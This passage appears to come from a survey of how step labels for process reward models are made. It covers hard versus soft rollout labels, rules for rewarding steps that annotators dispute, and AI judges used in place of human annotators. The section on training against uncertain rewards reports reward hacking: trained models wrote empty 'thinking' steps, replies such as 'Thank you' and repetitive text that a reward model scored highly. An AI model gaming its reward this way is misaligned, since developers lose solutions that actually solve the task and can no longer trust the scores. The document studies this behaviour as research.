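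Some projects try to correct for the solver's ability. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the rollout label by the solver's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. If the solver succeeds half the time both from the beginning and from a given step, the step has done no harm and its label becomes 1. *SCAN* uses these fractions only for steps shortly before the point where every continuation fails, because the real error is often a little earlier than that. It uses hard labels elsewhere.

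### Hard and soft rollout labels compared

The best-known comparison of hard and soft rollout labels favours hard ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations from each step and trained a PRM on each kind of label. At first the type of label made no difference, and both PRMs had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K reached 56.5 with far less data. These scores are from early 2025 and are now dated, but the gap shows how poorly rollouts replaced human judgment.

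The researchers then added an AI judge that looked for errors in the same solutions. In what they call consensus filtering, they kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts gave the same location for the first error. In one experiment the filter kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions, and the PRM trained on those did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all of them. When they filtered 3 million solutions and trained on the 1.5 million that remained, hard labels clearly did better than soft ones.

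Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. First, a correct step gets a soft label below 1 whenever the solver fails later, so the PRM learns to mark down good steps. Second, eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 0.5, the measured share is typically off by about 0.18. They also found that hard labels worked best when a step counted as wrong only if all eight continuations failed, and that raising this threshold made the PRM worse. Even the lowest threshold can mislabel correct steps on hard problems, since a solver that succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step will fail all eight times in 43% of cases.

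This doesn't show that step labels in general should be hard, because neither reason applies to people's votes in the same way. A vote share below 1 may reflect an annotator's mistake or an objection to the step itself, but not a solver's later failure. In their early trials, the researchers also used a different loss function for each kind of label, so the labels alone may not explain the result.

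Consensus filtering also measures agreement between two automatic methods, so it can keep solutions that mathematicians would disagree about and remove ones they would all agree on. PRM developers haven't settled on hard labels either. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), published eight months later, trains its PRM directly on soft rollout labels, on the grounds that values near 0.5 should have less influence than clear successes and failures.

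### The missing experiment with human step labels

None of these PRM studies trains a model on the share of annotators who approved each step, or trains one with a separate output for each annotator. The direct evidence for these methods comes from work on photographs, social media posts and everyday sentences, where people often disagree for reasons that have little to do with proof.

The usual benchmarks would also be a poor test of such a PRM. ProcessBench has one gold label per solution, so a PRM would get no credit for having learned how often people object to an unexplained step. It also leaves out the solutions its experts couldn't agree on, where that knowledge matters most.

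A first attempt could use PRM800K, whose released data includes labeler codes. A researcher could train one PRM with a single output and another with an output for each labeler, then compare them on the quality-control solutions that many labelers judged. Scoring both PRMs against the majority label, and again against the share of labelers who passed each step, would show how much the result depends on the choice of test. The quality-control set is small, so the comparison might miss a small difference between the PRMs.

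## Rewarding a step that annotators disagree about

However a developer trains a PRM, the model that writes the solutions learns from numerical rewards. If 60% of annotators would pass a step, its reward could be 1, 0, 0.6 or another number, and the developer has to choose the rule that sets it.

The choice affects one of the main safety arguments for step labels. Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding steps is safer than rewarding answers because it directly rewards a model for following a "human-endorsed" chain of thought. A model rewarded only for its answers may earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. They did not test this argument, because they never used PRM scores to train the model that writes the solutions. In their data, a "human-endorsed" step was usually one that a single labeler had passed.

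With several annotators, endorsement could mean that most people accept a step or that nobody objects to it. Uesato and colleagues suggest that step labels favour reasoning people can understand, which may help people notice when a model is doing something deceptive or unethical. That is a reason to take objections seriously. If 40% of qualified annotators reject a step because they can't follow it, rewarding it encourages reasoning that many people can't check. This concern is much smaller when the annotators understand the step and only wanted one more line of explanation.

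### Two solutions with almost the same score

Suppose solutions A and B each have ten steps. In A, 95% of annotators approve each step. In B, all annotators approve nine of the steps, but only 60% approve the other one. The table uses these approval shares as step scores.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the shares | 0.599 | 0.600 |
| Lowest share | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Average share | 0.95 | 0.96 |
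| Majority label for each step | All correct | All correct |
| Reject if more than 20% object to any step | Accepted | Rejected |
| Reject if anyone objects to any step | Rejected | Rejected |

The product is the chance that a solution passes if a different, randomly chosen annotator reads each step. It can differ from the share of annotators who would endorse the whole solution. That share is 60% for B, but for A it could range from 50%, if different people object to each step, to 95%, if the same people object every time. A project can determine A's share only by recording which annotators objected to each step.

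The product also falls as a solution gets longer. If A had 20 steps instead of ten, each with 95% approval, its product would be 0.36, while its lowest share would still be 0.95. Lightman and colleagues note this slight bias against long solutions. They compared the product and the minimum by checking only the answers, so the comparison couldn't show which rule better reflects what people endorse.

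Which solution deserves the higher reward depends on why people objected. Occasional labeling mistakes could easily produce 5% disapproval of a sound step, so A may contain no error. Such mistakes are much less likely to explain 40% disapproval. If the objectors to B have found an error, the minimum and the 20% veto correctly separate the two solutions. But if they object only because the step leaves out a reason that any reader could supply, B may be just as good as A.

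### Majority, veto and unanimity

Suppose ten annotators judge every step and, as in the earlier examples, each catches 70% of wrong steps and flags 5% of good ones. Suppose also that 30% of the annotator pool would reject a true step given without a reason. The table shows how often each rule would reject each kind of step, though the last column leaves out slips.

| Rule | Wrong steps | Good steps | True steps without a reason |
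|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: at least six object | 85% | Almost none | 5% |
| Veto: more than 20%, so at least three, object | 99.8% | 1.2% | 62% |
| Unanimity: at least one objects | Almost 100% | 40% | 97% |

Majority voting limits the influence of careless or eccentric annotators on the model. But a step that four in ten annotators reject gets the same reward as one that all ten accept, so training does not push the model to produce steps that the four would accept too.

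The veto catches errors very well, because so many annotators rarely all miss the same one by chance. But it lets a strict minority set the standard for everyone in most disputes about missing reasons. A developer who wants fuller explanations may be happy with that, although writing the requirement into the guidelines would be more honest.

Unanimity is the strongest form of "human-endorsed", but it becomes stricter as the panel grows. A panel of three of these annotators would reject 14% of good steps, compared with 40% for a panel of ten. On a panel of three, letting 20% of annotators veto a step is the same as requiring unanimity, since one person is a third of the panel.

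Strict rules can also penalise unusual but valid methods. Lightman and colleagues print a solution in which the model factorises x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4, a problem it solved in only 4.5% of attempts. The model uses the Sophie Germain identity to split x⁴ + 4 into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2), a step they say could be considered insightful. An annotator can check it by multiplying out the brackets, but one who doesn't know the identity and is in a hurry might reject it. If a quarter of annotators did so, a 20% veto would reject the step, and training would push the model away from the method because it is less well known.

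A project could reduce this problem by counting an objection only if the annotator names a fault and a second person confirms it. "I have never seen this identity" would not count because it names no fault, but a second person could check the claim that "this identity needs a factor of 4". The project would lose some protection against reasoning that people can't follow, since a confused annotator often can't say what is wrong.

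Lightman and colleagues used a 20% cut-off themselves, but to correct a model's bias rather than to protect a minority of annotators. To avoid paying for more human labels, they had their large PRM label the steps used to train smaller ones. They counted a step as incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of a negative label. They describe the threshold as arbitrary and chose it because the PRM slightly favoured positive labels.

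The effect may have been similar, though. A well-calibrated PRM trained on single labels from randomly assigned people predicts the share of labelers who would reject a step. This PRM was biased towards approval, so when it predicted 20%, slightly more than 20% of labelers would probably have rejected the step. If so, the smaller PRMs learned to fail some steps that most labelers would have passed.

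### Average approval and a penalty for spread

Using the share of annotators who approve a step as its reward avoids a sharp cut-off. Each additional approval raises the reward a little, so the minority's views count even when they don't prevail. But averaging the rewards across steps doesn't enforce a minimum standard for each step. In the example, B scores slightly higher than A because nine unanimously approved steps make up for the disputed one.

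A developer who wants to discourage disputed steps can subtract a penalty for spread. If p is the share who approve, the standard deviation of the votes is √(p(1 − p)), and the score becomes

score = p − k√(p(1 − p))

where k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 0.5, a step with 95% approval scores 0.84 and one with 60% scores 0.36. The minimum therefore favours A even more strongly than before. Multiplying the step scores has the opposite effect: A falls to 0.18 and B only to 0.36, because A pays a small penalty ten times. A rule meant to discourage serious disputes would then prefer the solution that contains one.

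The formula has another odd consequence. A step that 10% of annotators approve scores −0.05, while a step that nobody approves scores 0, because unanimous rejection has no spread. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, avoids negative scores by dividing instead of subtracting. Applied to yes-or-no votes, a simplified version of that formula is

score = p / (1 + λ√(p(1 − p)))

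where λ sets the size of the discount. This score always rises with approval. With either formula, however, the spread of yes-or-no votes follows entirely from the approval share, so the penalty adds no information and only changes how steeply the reward rises.

Spread tells a developer more when two items can have the same average but different amounts of disagreement, as when people give grades. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, work with comparisons between whole answers. Their model gives each answer a mean reward r and a spread s, and the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

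Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two rough labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the low bar is 0, the high bar is 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 16% chance of clearing the second, then both its mean and its spread must be about 0.5.

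They then used the model to pick the best of several answers. Scoring each answer by its mean minus a multiple of its spread led to choices that scored higher on another reward model, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. The labels for the two bars also came from AI systems, so although the result shows that caution can improve selection, it doesn't show that people would endorse the selected answers.

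A penalty for spread also differs from caution about a small sample, because only the caution shrinks as more people vote. If 60% of ten annotators approve a step, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.15. With 1,000 annotators and the same approval rate, the standard error falls to 0.015, but the standard deviation of the votes is 0.49 in both cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) adjusts for uncertainty in the estimate, not for spread. It estimates how reliable annotators are in different contexts, calculates a lower confidence bound for each answer's reward, and picks the answer with the highest bound.

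### Referring the step to someone else

A project can also send disputed steps to another reviewer before deciding how to reward them. This can correct mistakes, but if the annotators hold different standards, the reviewer only casts the deciding vote.

Uesato and colleagues tested something similar for final answers. Their system declined to answer the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, which cut its error rate from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those it answered. A reviewer who checked only the declined problems would therefore have seen nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers. The models are from 2022 and the problems had definite answers, so referring disputed steps to a reviewer may be less efficient.

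The reviewer may also be least reliable on the cases that need review. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, sample many solutions from a model and accept the most common answer if at least half of the solutions give it. Otherwise, a PRM chooses the solution whose lowest step score is highest. Han and colleagues warn that PRMs can choose badly on especially hard problems, which are also the ones likely to split the vote. These votes come from one model rather than from annotators, but the difficulty is similar. Combining vote share and PRM score for every answer was generally more robust than using the PRM only when the vote was split.

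Training can't stop for a reviewer each time a model writes a disputed step, so the project has to refer disputed steps to reviewers while it collects labels. Leaving an unresolved step out of the reward still amounts to scoring it. The step counts as fully approved if the reward is a product of step scores, and as zero if the reward is a sum.

### How the rule changes a published result

Uesato and colleagues report error ranges in which the low end counts only solutions where both raters found a mistake and the high end counts those where at least one did, so the width of each range shows how much the rule matters.

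The next table shows seven of their ten systems. Some models learned only from final answers and a few worked examples in the prompt, while others first learned to imitate human-written solutions. ORM stands for outcome reward model.

| What the model learned from | How the system chose a solution | Both raters | Average | Either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
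| Human solutions | Most common answer | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Final answers | ORM | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 2.6% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 0.5% | 3.8% | 7.1% |

The main contrast holds under every rule. In the first two rows, the model trained on final answers makes 1.6 to 1.8 times as many reasoning errors as the one trained on human solutions, and the third row is also worse than the fifth. But raters checked only 200 solutions per system, so half a percentage point is one solution. When both raters must agree, the third row has only about four solutions with reasoning errors and the fifth about one.

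Another finding does not hold under every way of counting disagreements. Uesato and colleagues report that training on ORM scores instead of final answers reduced reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%, closing much of the gap with systems trained on human solutions. If both raters must find an error, the rate instead rises from 2.1% to 2.6%, a difference of about one solution. If one rater is enough, it falls from 22.8% to 8.4%, a larger drop than in the average.

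Neither rule gives the true error rate. Raters often miss mistakes, so requiring two of them to agree discards real errors, while accepting every objection counts complaints such as the one about a blank line. Training on ORM scores probably helped, because a difference of more than 14 points under the looser rule is hard to attribute to false alarms alone. How much it helped is much less certain.

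The last three rows are too close to rank. The sixth has the lowest average and the lowest rate when both raters must agree, but the fifth has the lowest rate when one rater is enough. The system trained on ORM scores (sixth row) does better than the one trained on PRM scores (seventh row) under all three rules, but by a single solution or less. These figures can't show whether process or outcome rewards produced better reasoning in a model that had already learned from human solutions.

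### Training a model against uncertain rewards

A flawed reward does more damage when a model trains on it than when a program uses it to choose among finished solutions, because training can teach the model to exploit the reward's errors. The experiments below give only indirect evidence about disputed steps, because none of them trains a language model on steps with known votes from several people.

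The closest study is by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), who trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used its scores as rewards in *Stop Summation*. They compared two ways of combining step scores. Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards, so many well-scored steps can make up for a bad one. In their alternative, a solution's value is its lowest step score. The steps up to and including the worst one share that score, and later steps earn nothing.

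With sums, training collapsed at update 25. The model had learned to write the introductory "thinking" steps that the PRM scored highly, without solving the problem. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics tests was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the best average was 49.3. These scores are now dated, but the comparison supports the minimum as a safer rule when a model is trained to maximise its reward. However, under the minimum, one disputed step would determine the reward for all the uncontroversial steps before it.

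The minimum only delayed the problem. Around update 270, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all, and the PRM scored them highly. No rule for split judgments would help here, because annotators who look for wrong steps find none in an empty solution and can endorse every step of a chain of thought that doesn't answer the question.

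Checking final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3. The same mixture of rewards failed in another run with doubled PRM scores. The model started to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in many existing PRMs, the lowest score in a solution often falls on the step that states the answer. For such a PRM, a reward based on the minimum score is partly a check on the final answer, and disagreements about earlier steps may hardly affect it.

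Fang and colleagues provide the best evidence on split votes, though it concerns whole answers rather than individual steps. They trained reward models on comparisons that had divided annotators, then used each one to train a small language model. The language model quickly learned to exploit the reward model trained on majority labels, and its answers got worse as scored by a separate reward model. This happened even though the majority-label model had been more accurate on a standard test of reward models than the same kind of model trained on vote shares (75.9% compared with 71.7%).

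A reward model that learned a mean and a spread from the vote shares also degraded quickly, while the versions with the two extra labels per answer remained stable. Those labels added outside judgments of quality and also fixed the size of the spread, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from representing disagreement properly.

Singha tested the discount for disagreement directly, but with three simulated annotators and simple environments. In one environment, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Three "trap" squares give the agent 4 points each time it visits them. Over the last 100 attempts, the agent with the discount visited the traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 visits by an ordinary learning agent.

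The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2, which Singha presents as intended because the lost points came from the traps. But 274 trap visits are worth about 11 points per attempt, more than the average total reward, so the cautious agent seems to have reached the goal rarely, if at all. A language model trained with too large a penalty might similarly learn to avoid disputed steps by writing only safe, obvious ones and leaving the hard part of the problem undone.

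Singha's method also assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where annotators disagree or the agent's own value estimates disagree. That is plausible for an ambiguous step, but when every annotator misses an error, their votes agree, so a penalty based on disagreement among those votes does not lower the step's reward.

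## Replacing human annotators with AI judges

Many PRM projects now get their labels from models. When one AI judge labels every step, there is no disagreement to measure. An accurate judge would remove disagreement caused by annotators' mistakes, but if annotators had different standards, the judge applies one standard to every step and the labels no longer show the others.

In the earlier example of 1,000 steps that are true but give no reason, a PRM trained on one label per step, each from a randomly chosen annotator, could learn that three in ten people object to such steps. An AI judge would pass nearly all 1,000 if it were lenient and nearly none if it were strict. Switching to an AI judge can therefore lose information about disagreement even when each step had only one human label.

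### Matching the majority

An AI judge's labels can match most people's labels most of the time without showing where people disagree. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a system for measuring how AI agents work through problems. It uses a model to label each step as understanding the task, planning, reasoning, using a tool, verifying a result or committing to an answer. To check the labels, three people labelled 60 steps without seeing the model's choices, though one skipped four.

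The people agreed with each other 63.2% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.47. The model agreed with individual people 76.0% of the time, and it gave the majority label on 50 (90.9%) of the 55 steps that had one. Zhou and colleagues don't report how the votes were divided, but this can be inferred from the published percentages.

| How people voted | Steps | Steps where the model gave the majority label |
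|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 31 | 30 or 31 |
| Two against one | 24 | 19 or 20 |
| All different | 5 | – |

On nearly half of the 55 steps with a majority label, one annotator disagreed. A judge that always gave the majority label would score 100% on those 55 steps, but could match at most 81% of the individual labels. Its labels also wouldn't show which steps had divided the annotators, because it would give one label whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

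These labels describe a step's function, not its correctness, so a step that verifies a result badly still counts as verification. Zhou and colleagues also used this check to calibrate their instructions, so 90.9% may be a little high.

A separate check in the same work comes closer to judging correctness. Two people and the model looked for 17 kinds of error in 42 failed attempts at problems, which gave 714 yes-or-no decisions. The two people agreed with each other on 86.8% of them. The model agreed with the first person on 91.5% and with the second on 84.5%, an average of 88.0%. The first person confirmed 73% of the errors that the model flagged, while the published scores imply that the second confirmed only about 42%. Replacing both people with the model would therefore mostly preserve the first person's judgments. The figures can't show whether the second person missed errors or used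 a stricter definition of an error.

### Skipped steps and hidden errors

Teaching assistants know which steps a course lets students skip, but a model may lack this information. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared grading by teaching assistants and a model on 30 student submissions to a five-part proof problem in an undergraduate computer science course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built from OpenAI's o3-mini each chose a grade from the same rubric.

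The graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same grade for solution quality 86.7% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. The gap varied by part. On the fourth part, graduate assistants agreed with the model almost as often as with the undergraduates (67% and 70%). On the last part, the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of submissions, but the model agreed with each group on only 33%.

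The assistants often disagreed with each other because one had missed an error, but they disagreed with the model for other reasons. The model often graded real mistakes more harshly than they did, and it lowered grades for skipped steps that the course's conventions allowed. It sometimes also marked down a solution for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

Some of this seems to come from an unclear prompt. It contained the problem, the rubric and the instructor's solution, but a rubric can leave out much about what students may skip. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend writing such conventions down where the assistants can edit them. They studied one problem in one course, and o3-mini dates from early 2025, so a current model with the conventions in its prompt might do much better. Even then, its labels would follow only that course's standard.

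However, AI judges are not strict about everything. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues inserted errors into correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa was 0.76 between the two experts and below 0.70 between each model and the human grades.

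With a reference solution and a marking scheme, 17 of 18 model configurations gave grades that were too high on average, and the mean excess across all 18 was 1.5 points. Without those materials, nine of 13 gave grades that were too low. GPT-5's grades went from 0.98 points too high with the materials to 0.87 too low without them. The wording of the prompt also affected grades. With the same reference solution and marking scheme, Kimi K2.5's grades were 2.1 to 2.9 points too high, depending on which of three prompt templates was used. A developer who writes the prompt therefore also influences how strict the grading is, perhaps without noticing.

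The two studies are easier to reconcile if leniency has more than one cause. The same judge can grade too high when it overlooks a planted error and too low when it penalizes a harmless omission. Its average strictness then depends on how many errors and omissions the solutions contain, so the average does not reliably predict how the judge will treat a particular kind of step.

Nader and colleagues compared GPT-4o, now an old model, with three experts and found it more lenient on some sets of proofs and stricter on others. On the proofs written from the plain question, GPT-4o's kappa with the experts averaged 0.50, compared with 0.68 among the experts. It passed 27% of Mistral Large's proofs, while the experts passed 12%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was asked to reason step by step, its proofs averaged 7,611 words. GPT-4o passed none of them, while the experts passed 18%. Each percentage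 comes from 11 problems, so each difference amounts to about two proofs.

### The case for AI judges

Human annotation is expensive when the steps are hard. Annotating and reviewing Hard2Verify took about 16 minutes per step. Ke and colleagues paid only about 8 cents each for simple human labels of short texts and images ($4,078 for 52,500 labels). AI judges are therefore likely to save the most on difficult proofs, where qualified people are also hardest to find.

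A judge can also take less compute than rollouts. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used about 23,040 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps with rollouts, or about 83 seconds per step, because a model had to finish each solution eight times from every step. An AI judge can label all the steps of a solution after reading it. In their comparison on the same solutions, a PRM trained on the judge's labels picked a right answer from 64 candidates for 78.6% of problems, compared with 76.0% for one trained on rollout labels. The difference is small, and these scores are dated.

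Consistency is another advantage. If a project changes its rule about missing reasons, a judge can relabel the whole dataset under the new rule, while a team of people would have to learn it and might drift back to old habits. Yang and colleagues, for example, wrote a prompt that instructs the judge to mark a later step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, but correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. This rule settles a question on which human annotation projects have given opposite instructions.

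AI judges may also find errors that people miss. The assistants in the proof course and the human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* both missed some. This is a strong reason to use a model to judge correctness, because another person may miss the same errors.

Figures for the accuracy of AI judges go out of date quickly. Yang and colleagues had step labels from three models released in 2024 checked by people with university degrees, who accepted 66.8% of the labels from GPT-4o, 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.3% from o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The jump to o1 shows that the first two figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of later judges.

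Even 96.3% doesn't mean people would have given the same labels. The checkers saw the model's verdict and its rationale, and accepted a label if both seemed reasonable. For the claim about the cycle in powers of 7, the same checker might accept both "correct, because the reader can fill the gap" and "incorrect, because the solution gives no reason". A judge could then score highly whichever label it chose.

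The checkers may also have been swayed by the rationale. Zhou and colleagues found no obvious sign of such an effect when they showed people the model's label on a separate set of 60 steps. They agreed with the model 67.2% of the time, less often than people who hadn't seen its labels. But the two sets contained different steps, and these 60 may have been harder.

Researchers can at least measure and reduce a systematic bias. Ospanov and colleagues had models argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair those arguments were. For Gemini 3 Pro, taking the most common of 16 grades gave an average excess of 1.38 points and a weighted kappa of 0.45, while the new method gave 0.34 points and 0.63. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it brings the model's grades closer to a standard that somebody has already chosen.

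### Asking a model how people would split

A project could ask an AI judge what share of annotators would pass a step, rather than for a verdict, and use the answer as a soft label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this kind of prediction on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They tried 60 set-ups that differed in model size (from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters), prompt and type of training.

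The main comparison was between ordinary chat models, trained on human preferences, and DeepSeek-R1 models. The DeepSeek-R1 models learned to reason either through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or from the output of a model trained that way. Verifiable rewards come from checking answers automatically, which is possible for many mathematics problems. The models in each comparison shared a base model.

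On items that had strongly divided people, the R1 models came closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on questions with one right answer makes it harder for a model to represent several defensible ones. In the 40 examples they read, the R1 models' outputs usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat models' outputs took more account of annotators' different backgrounds. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped.

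The table shows how far the predicted share was from the real one on these items, averaged across the five datasets and all model sizes using the published results for each dataset.

| Model | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 26 points | 24 points |
| Chat model, asked to reason first | 21 points | 24 points |
| R1 model | 25 points | 26 points |

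The differences are modest, and without examples the R1 models did slightly better than chat models that answered immediately. The test is also odd because between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority on every item. A program that always answered "50%" would therefore never be off by more than 17 points, and it would beat every average in the table.

Telling disputed items from settled ones is a more useful skill. On 1,000 randomly chosen items per dataset, the R1 models were not significantly worse at this, and their predicted shares were closer to the human ones in 62% of comparisons. The study is good evidence that these models were overconfident when people were divided, but weaker evidence that training with verifiable rewards made them worse at recognising disagreement in general.

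No one seems to have replicated the result with 2026 models or with reasoning steps, and it could change in either direction. Newer models have had far more training with verifiable rewards, but they may also know more about how annotators behave. Mathematical steps are closer to that training than hate speech is, which might help a model find errors but still leave it poor at predicting which annotators would object to a missing reason.

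Human labels remained valuable in the same study. Small models trained on thousands of people's judgments predicted how annotators would split better than the best large model did on most of the datasets. But they almost completely failed to recognise which chatbot comparisons would divide people.

### Several models in place of several people

A project could also run one judge many times, or several different judges once each, and treat the split in their votes as if it came from people. Repeated votes from one model are the weaker option. Ni and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model and compared the resulting split with the one the model gave when asked for it directly. On the most disputed items, the direct answer was closer to the human split in 98% of 120 comparisons. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label, so a method that makes a judge more accurate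 can also make it a worse guide to disagreement.

Repeated sampling mostly measures how much a model's answers vary, and wrong answers can vary very little. In the Olympiad study, GPT-4o's grades from a single attempt were 3.06 points too high on average. When Ospanov and colleagues instead took the most common of 16 grades, the average was still 3.06 points too high.

The Olympiad grades give little support for the idea that different models balance out one another's biases. Since 17 of the 18 configurations were too generous, a panel drawn from them would usually have been too generous. If the models largely agreed about a proof, they might all have missed the same error.

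Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to human standards. When Yang and colleagues used two different models to produce rollout labels for 1,000 solutions, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower in longer solutions. Much of that disagreement probably comes from differences in how well the models solve problems.

Ke and colleagues come closest to comparing a group of models with a group of people. Their system has three AI annotators and a verifier that settles on one label, which counts as correct if at least two of five people chose it. If people split three to two on a question with two possible answers, either answer passes. This fairly avoids penalising a judge for a defensible choice, but it gives no credit for recognising that the item was disputed. They also compare models with people using Fleiss' kappa, which summarises agreement across a whole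 dataset, so similar values would not show that models and people disagree about the same items.

For reasoning steps, someone would have to collect votes from a dozen people and several models on the same steps, then check whether the steps that divide the models also divide the people. The comparison should treat false steps separately from true steps that lack a reason. A false step might divide both models and people because it is hard to check. But every model could label the claim about the cycle in powers of 7 as true while half the people still wanted a proof.
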